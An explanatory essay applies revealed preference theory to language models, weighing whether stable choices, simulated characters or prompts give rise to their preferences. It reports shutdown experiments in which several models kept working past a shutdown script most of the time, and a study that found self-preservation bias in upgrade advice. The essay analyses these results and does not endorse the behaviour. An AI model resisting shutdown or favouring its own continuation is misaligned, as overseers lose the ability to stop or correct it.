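# Whether language models have preferences that their choices can reveal

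## What revealed preference theory assumes about the chooser

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result a revealed preference. For example, a commuter who pays for the train when the bus is cheaper gives some evidence of how much she dislikes buses. Her revealed preference can differ from her stated preference, which is what she says she prefers when asked in the abstract. In the last few years, researchers have applied this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They offer a model many choices, work out a scale of value that would explain its picks, and compare that scale with the values the model states in its answers. Researchers disagree about what the result describes. Some think a stable pattern of choice is itself a preference. Others attribute the preference to a character that the model produces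 text as, and a third group thinks the preference forms only when someone asks.

People care about this because of shutdown. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it does not mind being switched off, then acts to stay on in a test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which models did something like the second part. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models used a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models received a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

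In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues assume that safety training teaches models to deny any motive of self-preservation, which would make a question like "Do you want to survive?" useless. They mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Older questionnaire results cast doubt on this assumption. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more of this training expressed more desire to avoid shutdown.

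Even if a model says one thing about shutdown and does another, this shows a gap between its stated and revealed preferences only if it has some preference about shutdown that its answer could report and its conduct could express. The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues does not establish that. They had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason for the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow it cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to call the command, and, as Thorstad reports, they stopped resisting. For most of the models, this looks more like confusion over instructions than a wish to survive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a similar verdict on two other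 studies of self-preservation: their scenarios were so pointed that researchers cannot yet tell a strategy of staying on from simpler behaviour that the scenario triggers.

Before asking whether a model's words match its choices, we need to know when choices reveal a preference. Economists have studied that question for almost ninety years.

### From purchases to preferences

Economists in the 1930s used utility, a quantity nobody could observe, to explain what people buy. They had tried to remove it from their theory, but in 1938 Paul Samuelson complained in *Economica* that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson then imposed a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference,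 which says that a shopper who has revealed a preference for one bundle over another must never reveal the opposite preference.

Revealed preference theory has never required its users to believe that nothing lies behind a choice. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that many readers have been wrong to see the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to do away with talk of preferences, and that from about mid-1938 he favoured ordinal utility, in which only the order of the options matters, not the size of the differences between them.

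A shopper can violate the weak axiom by buying more of whichever fruit is more expensive. On Monday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears, spending 10. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears, again spending 10. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, so by choosing Monday's basket she revealed that she prefers it. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket would also have cost 8, so on Tuesday she revealed the opposite preference, which violates the axiom.

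The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it misses longer cycles, in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, forbids cycles of any length. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist can see what the shopper would buy at every possible price. Real data are only a short list of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat introduced a condition that can be applied to such a list, which Hal Varian later named the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, the shopper must not have bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

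Afriat proved that this condition is exactly the right one. A list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function (one that rises with more goods, has no jumps and shows diminishing returns) could have produced every purchase on the list. In practice an economist looks for a utility level U and a positive weight λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

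U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

If such numbers exist, so does the utility function, but none exist for the fruit shopper. With Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2, the condition requires that U₂ − U₁ be at most λ₁(8 − 10), which is −2λ₁, and that U₁ − U₂ be at most −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

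GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and people often fail it, sometimes by very little. Economists therefore also report the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it using a number e between 0 and 1. One basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes the weaker comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of the values that work). The fruit shopper spent 10 each day and turned down a basket worth 8. At any e above 0.8, both comparisons hold and contradict each other. At 0.8 neither is strict, so the contradiction disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists read as wasting up to a fifth of her budget.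 Another index also gives a fifth, because a trader who bought each basket from her and sold her the other, at the prices she had just revealed, could make 2 each day, or 4 out of the 20 she spent.

Andrews (2026), who proposes GARP as a test for language models in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the CCEI can equal exactly 1 even though GARP fails. This happens when a rejected basket cost the same as the chosen one, because even the slightest reduction in e then removes the comparison. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties extremely unlikely under fairly mild conditions, which Andrews sets out.

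A shopper with no preferences can also pass the test. Suppose she spends her 10 each day at a random point along the line of baskets she can just afford. She contradicts herself only if Monday's basket falls in the third of Monday's line that she could also afford on Tuesday, and Tuesday's basket falls in the third of Tuesday's line that she could also have afforded on Monday. The chance of this is one in nine, so she passes the two-day test eight times out of nine. Economists call the chance of catching a random chooser the power of the test, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand insist that a high pass rate is convincing only when the power is also high. More purchases and more varied prices raise the power.

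### How a language model comes to choose

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives option A a 51% probability makes the same choice as one that gives it 99%.

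The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text in front of it. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token across an enormous body of writing by many people. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, partly with human feedback, so that the model answers questions as a helpful assistant would. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but the text changes. Whoever deploys the model usually puts a system prompt, which may assign a role, set rules or supply facts, before the user's message. Earlier turns of a conversation also affect each new answer.

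A chooser of this kind does not fit GARP neatly, since GARP has no room for someone who picks A seven times in ten. Researchers mostly use random utility models instead, and they took the two commonest from psychology and statistics. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that each option has an average value for the chooser and a spread around it. On each occasion the chooser in effect draws a value for each option and takes the higher. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived in 1952 at a formula with almost the same behaviour and simpler arithmetic. Give each option a score u. Then

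P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model should pick A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73% of the time. Thurstone's version, with the same averages and independent normal spreads of 1 for both options, gives 76%. Scores of this kind are what researchers mean by a fitted utility. Only the differences count, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

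The formula can be tested because the same scores have to work for all pairs. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and a hundred scores must predict the choice in each. If a third option C scores −0.5, the model should prefer B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Suppose instead that it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best fit then gives all three options the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

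A language model's last step converts a score for each token into a probability using the same exponential rule as the Bradley–Terry formula, so the formula automatically fits any single question with two permitted answers. This fit can mislead, because the scores belong to the answer tokens in that one context. It takes further evidence to show that an option keeps the same score from one question to the next.

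Demuynck and Hjertstrand mention that a random utility model has two readings. It may describe one individual whose valuation varies from occasion to occasion, or a population of people with fixed tastes, from which each observation draws a different member. Both can produce the same choice percentages, so a good fit doesn't show which reading applies. We know which one applies to a commuter because we can see that she is one person. It is much less obvious for a language model, which learned from the writing of millions of people and can take on many roles.

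### Four assumptions

Several other things must be true of the shopper who bought the more expensive fruit before GARP supports the conclusion that she has no coherent preferences. If any one of them were false, that would explain the same two receipts.

Revealed preference theory first assumes that the same chooser made all the choices. Suppose a couple shares a bank card, and one of them likes apples and shops on Mondays while the other likes pears and shops on Tuesdays. Their combined purchases may look inconsistent even though each person chose consistently. Economists long treated a household as one consumer, but Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household data often violate the restrictions this implies, including GARP. Economists have usually responded by modeling each member as having their own preferences and treating the household's purchases as the outcome of a bargain between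 the members.

One of the shutdown studies has the same problem. Migliarini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 variants of a software upgrade scenario, in which the new system was on average a little better than the old. Each model saw each variant twice, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the old system when it played the old one and installing the new system when it played the new one. Most of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. The researchers argue that a rational agent would give the same advice in both roles, so the reversals are evidence of a bias towards self-preservation.

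That conclusion follows if the same chooser is answering in both roles. But Migliarini and colleagues define the "self" as the agent's operational identity within a given context, and their prompts supply a new identity each time. Two lawyers, each arguing for their own client, would produce the same reversals without either being inconsistent. Andrews is more cautious about his own tests and recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers should agree across roles. We think he is right that inferring a preference requires holding the role fixed. The finding is still a good reason not to let a model advise on its own replacement, whether or not the same chooser is answering in both roles.

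The second assumption is that the chooser understands the options the same way each time, and the same way the researcher does. If the shopper takes a high price as a sign of quality, apples at 2 and apples at 1 are different goods to her, and she bought more of the one she thought was better. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give a clearer example. Someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled in alphabetical order, and picks A because he likes to take the file on top. He never looks inside the files, but an observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate.

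Revealed preference theory assumes that a chooser faces the same options however they are described. This assumption matters more for a language model, which meets its options only as descriptions, than for a shopper who can see the fruit on a stall. Andrews warns that a model may answer differently when the same choice is reworded or its words are reordered. He would count that as a violation, which is right for his purpose of measuring incoherence and training it away. But a changed answer is harder to interpret for someone who wants to know what the model prefers. It may mean that the model has no preference, or that the two descriptions presented it with different options.

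Third, the preferences have to stay the same between observations. If the shopper stopped liking apples on Monday night, her receipts show a change of taste, not irrationality. Language models may have some advantage over people here, because a model's weights do not change from one question to the next, and it can answer a thousand of them without getting tired or bored. But fixed weights only guarantee that the rule turning text into probabilities stays the same. They do not settle whether anything like a ranking of outcomes also stays the same as the text changes, which is the question at issue. Asking all the questions in one conversation adds to the problem, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

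The last assumption is that the choice matters to the chooser, which is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true of shoppers. Dziewulski and colleagues observe that every possible list of purchases is consistent with a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets, since such a consumer could choose any of them. Economists rule this case out by assuming that there is always a slightly different basket the consumer would like better, usually one with more in it. This is hardly controversial for people spending their own money. But a language model allocating an imaginary budget has no money to lose and will not consume what it chooses, so we need other evidence that it wants more of what is on offer.

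Consistent choices don't prove that the chooser is acting on preferences either. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an economist who treats the individual as a robot that takes in a description of a choice and returns a chosen item. The robot's choices might satisfy every axiom, but they write that this would be a fact about its procedure and would have no mental meaning. In their more extreme case, a man has a clear idea of what makes him happy, but a fault in his "operating system" makes him systematically choose whatever makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so by Afriat's theorem a utility function would fit them, but it would rank his options in the reverse of his real order.

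Rubinstein and Salant distinguish behavioural preferences from mental preferences. Behavioural preferences are whatever ranking reproduces a person's choices. Mental preferences are the person's actual attitudes to the options, and may extend to situations in which they will never choose. Standard economics treats the two as identical, but Rubinstein and Salant see no reason in advance to assume this. The revealed preference axioms test only for behavioural preferences. Someone who complains that a model says one thing about shutdown and does another is complaining about its mental preferences, or about something that plays the same role in a model.

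### Statements, hypothetical choices and consequential choices

How much a piece of evidence depends on these assumptions varies with how the researcher obtained it. The weakest evidence is a statement, in which the model answers a general question about what it values. In a hypothetical choice, the model picks between options in a described scenario but will not have to carry out its choice or live with the result. A consequential choice takes effect, as when the model says which of two tasks it would rather do and then has to do it.

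The shutdown literature has examples of statements, hypothetical choices and consequential choices. A model asked "Do you want to survive?" answers with a statement. The upgrade decisions in the study by Migliarini and colleagues are hypothetical, since no system is replaced whatever the model advises. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* studies one very small model's choice between KEEP and STOP, which is also hypothetical, and explicitly warns that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or an intention. The maths-problem experiment comes closest to a consequential choice, because what the model did with the script determined whether it went on working.

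Disagreement between two of these grades can have several explanations. For example, a model might decline to state any wish to continue but still choose KEEP in a scenario, because a question about its wishes prompts a practised answer about being an AI, while the scenario resembles a puzzle. Comparing a statement with a hypothetical choice only tests whether two kinds of text agree. Testing whether the text agrees with what the model goes on to do requires a comparison with a consequential choice. Far fewer experiments make this comparison, because the researcher has to build a setting in which the choice changes something.

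It makes sense to trust people's consequential choices most because they have to live with the results. A shopper who misreports her tastes in a survey loses nothing, but one who buys the wrong fruit has to eat it or throw it away, so she has a reason to choose what she likes. This reasoning depends entirely on the fourth assumption. When a model picks the task it must then perform, the choice takes effect, but it can leave the model worse off only if one task can be worse for it than another. The model may not even treat real and hypothetical choices differently. The researcher knows which choices are real, but the model has only the text of the prompt, which can read exactly the same in both cases.

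## The view that a stable pattern of choice is a preference

Some philosophers and economists hold that to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A over B across a range of circumstances. The chooser doesn't need to have a stake in the outcome. Suppose a language model picks summarising over translating however a researcher words the question, whatever other tasks are on the list, and whether or not it then has to do the work. On this view, the model prefers summarising, whether or not translating would be unpleasant for it.

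The argument's two premises are that preferences are dispositions of this kind and that language models have some of them. Neither premise is about consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view similar to the first premise and stress that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent. The main attraction of the first premise is that it matches how people already talk. People say that a colleague prefers the train to the bus without examining her brain, and most people talk about dogs in the same way. Anyone who thinks a pattern of choice is enough for a preference in the colleague and the dog, but not in a model with the same pattern, needs to explain the difference.

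### Three accounts of what a preference is

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold the most austere version of this view. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they treat a preference as only a summary of choices. They conclude that findings about the brain cannot refute an economic model, because the model does not describe the brain. A researcher who fits a utility scale to a language model's choices can define preference the same way, and then no argument about machine minds can refute her result. But a summary of choices doesn't explain them. "It picked A because it prefers A" would only mean that it picked A, as it usually does. The summary also gives no reason to expect the next choice to fit the pattern.

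The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) also ties preference to behaviour, but allows a preference to be more than a record of past choices. A preference can be a disposition to choose, much as fragility is a disposition to break. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never falls, and a commuter can prefer the train in a week when a strike leaves her only the bus. A claim about a disposition goes beyond the observed choices, so later choices can show that it is false.

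According to interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This is Lederman and Mahowald's definition. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Because each is defined in terms of the other, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, fitting them to the whole pattern of behaviour.

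Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that models have such states comes from names. When a photocopier prints the word "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because an author once used it to write about him. But a language model can invent a name for something newly created, with no earlier use of that name to copy. This would be easy to explain if the model had intentions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. The evidence from names does little to answer that question, because intending a word to stand for something is very different from preferring one outcome to another.

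The three accounts differ in how they treat a choice that breaks the pattern. Suppose the model picks summarising 95 times out of 100. Gul and Pesendorfer's approach records the 95 and the 5. On the dispositional account, something may have interfered with the disposition in the five cases, just as packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking. An interpretationist can call the five choices mistakes if a false belief explains them. For instance, the model may have taken one task for the other because the list was laid out confusingly.

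Economists who take preferences to be mental states are often called mentalists. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend this position in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but accept because their best theories refer to them. On this view, choices are evidence of a preference rather than the preference itself, and other evidence may count too. Mentalism need not exclude language models. A mentalist would ask whether the best theory of how a model works includes states that function as preferences, and could look for such states inside the model.

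### Why choices alone do not fix a preference

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises an objection to the first premise that applies to any chooser with beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he falsely believes that Juliet is dead. His choice does not reveal that he prefers death to a life with her, even though a life with her is available. To infer his preference from his choice, we need to know what he believes his options are.

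Amartya Sen has an example in which the options change the chooser's beliefs. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept instead of going home. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. Your choices look inconsistent only because the extra option told you something about the acquaintance. Language models are especially prone to this problem because they have to work out their situation from text that includes the list of options. Adding "write a computer virus" to a list of tasks might change a model's choice between two harmless ones by making the prompt look like a safety test.

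Thoma replies that the objection requires only a limited concession. The theorist has to describe the options as the agent understands them, which brings in some facts about the agent's mind, but the preference between those options can still be a matter of behaviour. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it helps someone studying a language model less, because much of the difficulty is working out how the model understands its options.

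Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, make the dependence on beliefs exact. They asked four models to diagnose patients from clinical evidence, and wanted to know how bad each model treated a missed illness as being, compared with a false alarm. If the model gives the illness a probability p, and can only answer "ill" or "not ill", then answering "ill" has the lower expected cost when

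cost of a missed illness / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p.

Suppose a model answers "ill". If it thinks the probability of illness is 10%, it must be treating a missed illness as more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, whereas at 50% it need only treat a missed illness as slightly worse. The same answer can therefore imply different preferences, depending on the probability the model assigns.

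Yamin and colleagues dealt with this by also asking the models for their probabilities. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) points out that asking people what they believe can change what they do next, whereas a researcher can ask a model for its belief in one context window and its decision in another. But the probability a model states may not match what it believes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report an argument by Keeling and Street that no current method of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. The randomness of text generation affects the number a model reports, and settings such as temperature affect how often it repeats an answer. The probability of the next token is the probability of a string of text, which need not be the model's confidence that the claim is true.

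Yamin and colleagues tested how much such errors would matter by adding random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average. The typical estimate of the models' relative costs moved by no more than 2.5%. This suggests that random errors have little effect on the estimates, but the test would not reveal a model whose decisions systematically relied on different probabilities from the ones it reported.

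### Goals and mistakes

Even complete knowledge of an agent's beliefs would leave another gap. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its errors in pursuing them. They split an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each outcome is for it, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, the rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and has to work backwards from

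p(R) = π.

Many pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. For example, the behavior of a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it could be explained in at least three ways. It might want the room at 20 degrees and pursue this goal competently. It might want the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and always do the worst thing for that goal. Or it might want nothing and just follow a rule. Watching the thermostat for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behavior in every possible situation. Rubinstein and Salant's man with the faulty operating system is a human example of the second explanation.

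Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's work goes into showing that choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem. Any pair that reproduces a policy contains all the instructions needed to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are nearly that simple, because each can be built by adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "treat whatever this agent does as its goal" or "ignore the goal and do this". The account we would think correct for a human being, with real aims and many biases, is likely to be more complicated. Favoring simpler accounts therefore does not guarantee that we will find the correct one, and may lead us away from it.

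For Gul and Pesendorfer this is harmless, because every pair predicts the same choices, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what an agent is trying to do or how to help it. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a model that kept working may have been competently pursuing survival or misreading its instructions. Google DeepMind's clearer instructions ended the resistance, which suggests a misreading, but only if they removed an error without also giving the model a new goal.

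Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they determine what counts as a mistake and cannot be derived from observation. The most common is that the agent is roughly rational and its errors are random. Yamin and colleagues assume this when they fit their costs, using the same exponential rule as the Bradley–Terry formula. A researcher could instead assume that the errors have a particular structure. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that economists have gained useful ideas by interpreting people's irrational behaviour through an idealised model. One example is satisficing, in which a person stops searching at the first option that is good enough. Evidence from inside the language model might help, but someone would still have to decide which internal states count as its goals.

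Another assumption is that an agent's considered statements are a guide to its aims. This works well enough for people, who can say "I pressed the wrong button", but it creates a problem for research on whether models do what they say. If researchers use a model's statements to decide which of its choices were mistakes, they cannot count agreement between the statements and the remaining choices as a finding.

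### Thermostats and lookup tables

A thermostat is also a test case for how little should be required for having a preference. It reliably brings about 20 degrees rather than 18, on cold days and mild ones, so by the first premise it seems to have a preference. Dennett accepts something close to this. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett thinks that treating a system as a believer with desires, which he calls the intentional stance, is justified when it gives predictions that we could not feasibly get by treating the system as a physical mechanism or a designed device. He allows that it may be useful to treat a thermostat this way, but insists on crediting it with as little as possible, at most the belief that something is too something. This is because a thermostat cannot distinguish rooms and temperatures from anything else that affects its sensor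 in the same way. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, for example, the thermostat will heat a room that is already hot.

So one can accept the first premise without overstating how much thermostats resemble people, but the premise limits what a researcher can conclude from choices. If a model always picks the option described as saving more lives, it may prefer that more people live, or it may prefer descriptions with larger numbers or approving words. These explanations predict the same choices unless the researcher varies the numbers and the wording separately.

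Lookup tables raise a different problem. Suppose a table stores the winner of every pair from a ranking of a hundred tasks. Its choices will be consistent, and a fitted utility will predict all of them. But the table has no answer if a researcher adds a task or rewords one, so it lacks any disposition to choose across a range of circumstances. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine without this weakness, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one each time. If its stored replies favoured summarising in every context, the first premise would imply that it prefers summarising. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add a condition about how the choices come about, which is a step towards mentalism.

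Millière and Buckner explain why a language model is not literally Block's machine. Models memorise some of their training text, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in it. A model that gives sensible answers to thousands of new comparisons must be using something more general than stored answers, but that need not be a ranking. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to make legal moves, and its internal activity tracked the state of the board. Further work suggested that it relied on many local rules, some of them in conflict, and added up their results. A language model might choose between outcomes in the same way, and its choices could look like a ranking as long as the rules agreed.

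### Whether language models have the dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They are much more tentative about desires. They find evidence that models act on something like plans, but leave open whether models have the dispositions that desires require.

Some of the positive evidence comes from coding agents, language models with access to files and software tools. These agents break a task into smaller goals, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that the agent wants to finish the task. But the user supplied the goal, and each session begins without memory of earlier ones. Training, system prompts and user instructions may also push the agent's behaviour in different directions.

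Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with bargaining games, whose results are hard to interpret. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of behaviour as evidence that models can reason about other players. But the model also chose differently because of something earlier in the text, which counts a little against a stable preference about how to split money.

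They regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires. If a small change to a prompt produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal in different ways. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. Both replies limit what researchers can infer from a model's choices. If every conversation has its own agent, researchers cannot pool choices from thousands of conversations and call the result one agent's preferences. If the only stable goal is to please, a choice between two outcomes mostly shows what the model expects the user to like.

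The diagnosis experiment found both stability and instability in models' choices. Researchers have reported a good deal of coherence in such choices, as Andrews notes, and here a single set of costs matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues then added to the prompt the probability the model had given in a separate conversation. When they fitted the costs again, the match for GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 75% to 100%. But the costs had changed, and the models now behaved as though passing the case to someone else had a higher cost than before. A person who became more willing to decide after hearing her own estimate read back would likewise have preferences that were consistent within each setting but differed between the two.

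Frankish accepts the intentional stance but thinks that language models have almost no desires. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about where the novelist Balzac was married, and found that he could predict the gist of its answers only by supposing that it believed the wedding took place in Berdychiv. He therefore attributes a great many beliefs to models. But the intentional stance assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he sees no needs in a language model. It does not have to feed itself or keep friends, so it gains nothing by informing or persuading anyone. The only desire he attributes to it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and must reply as a cooperative speaker would.

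Frankish's chat game explains a conversation about Balzac well. It less obviously explains a choice between two tasks when either answer would be equally cooperative. If a model still reliably picks the same task, crediting it with a further desire lets us predict that choice, which the chat game alone does not. A defender of Frankish could reply that the model answers as it expects a cooperative speaker to answer, but then the preference may belong to that imagined speaker, which is the simulator view. Frankish does not treat people as mere players of the chat game because their talk is connected to everything else they do. Coding agents now do much more than talk, so this difference between people and models is smaller than it was when he tested ChatGPT 3.5.

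Much of this dispute assumes that beliefs and desires are clear enough in humans to serve as a standard. Jessica Hullman's blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes fun of that assumption. It is a dialogue in which a speaker tries to present a study of medical decisions by language models, and the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker answers that people's beliefs are not clearly defined or consistent either, and that what people report depends on how researchers ask. The audience goes on to reject "risk", "representation" and "internal" as well.

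Hullman was not replying to Frankish, and she says in the comments that she does not mean we should casually apply the word "beliefs" to whatever a model professes. Her point counts against requiring a model's beliefs to be more consistent than a person's. But some things fail to meet even a vague standard. People's beliefs may shift with the question, yet nobody doubts that a thirsty person wants water. Researchers have not found anything as certain as that in a language model.

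### What the view predicts about statements and actions

The three accounts differ most over what it would mean for a model's statements to conflict with its choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's account makes no prediction about whether the two will agree, because the choices settle the preference and a conflicting statement is just another output. The dispositional account predicts that choices will stay consistent when a researcher changes the wording, the other options or the consequences. It predicts that choices will match the model's statements only if the disposition extends to how the model answers questions about itself, which it may not.

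Interpretationists also have to explain a language model's statements, because talking is most of what it does. They should expect its statements and choices to mostly agree, and each exception to have a cause, such as a misunderstanding or training that rewards one kind of answer. Goldstein and Levinstein even suggest that unstable answers might be evidence of lying. That explanation needs independent evidence, because a researcher who can explain every mismatch as a lie will never find evidence against a preference.

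Those who put choices first should expect a model's earlier choices to predict its later ones better than its statements do. Yamin and colleagues nearly tested this. They asked each model what costs it would use, and found that the stated costs matched only 24% to 60% of its decisions, while the costs they inferred matched 61% to 82%. The comparison favored the inferred costs, because the researchers had estimated them from the same decisions. In some tasks the models almost always passed the case on, so any costs that favored doing so would have matched most decisions. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, the inferred costs matched 61% of decisions and its stated costs for individual cases matched 60%. A fairer comparison would infer the costs from half of the cases and test whether they predicted the other half better than the stated costs did.

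## The view that the preferences belong to a simulated character

According to the simulator view, a language model produces text as many different characters, and any preferences in the text belong to those characters. A novelist can write a miser in one chapter and a spendthrift in the next without sharing either's attitude to money. Pooling the choices of different characters would be like treating a couple who share a bank card as one shopper. Someone who holds this view can agree that a stable pattern of choice is a preference, but will say that it belongs to a character and that the researcher has wrongly attributed it to the model.

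### From simulators to role play

Before language models became capable, people who worried about advanced AI mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal without further help, genies that follow orders, or oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that models like GPT are simulators instead. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* retells one of the essay's examples. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer, the same model gave a clever one. The model was continuing a piece of text both times, but only the second text had a clever speaker in it. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to people with opposite aims.

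A model trained only to predict words learns about characters because knowing who wrote a text helps to predict the rest of it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each made up of ten statements by a single author, without labels showing who wrote which. The articles the network generated divided in almost the same way: 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. When he set the network's internal state to its average for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

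The network as a whole has no coherent opinion on the matters its authors dispute, though most of the articles it generates express one. Andreas concludes that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, we should look for beliefs only in the individual authors it represents in a given context. He thinks the same is true of desires, since real authors write to achieve something. The encyclopedia example doesn't test the claim about desires, because its authors have none. Product reviews come closer to testing it. Andreas describes a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews that learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product. He also admits that larger models lose track of their characters. One model's narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them when they were a child.

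Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. When the system prompt describes a character, such as a helpful AI, the model continues as someone who fits that description might. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who works out the part while playing it. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot that agrees to do the same only makes each answer consistent with the ones before. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

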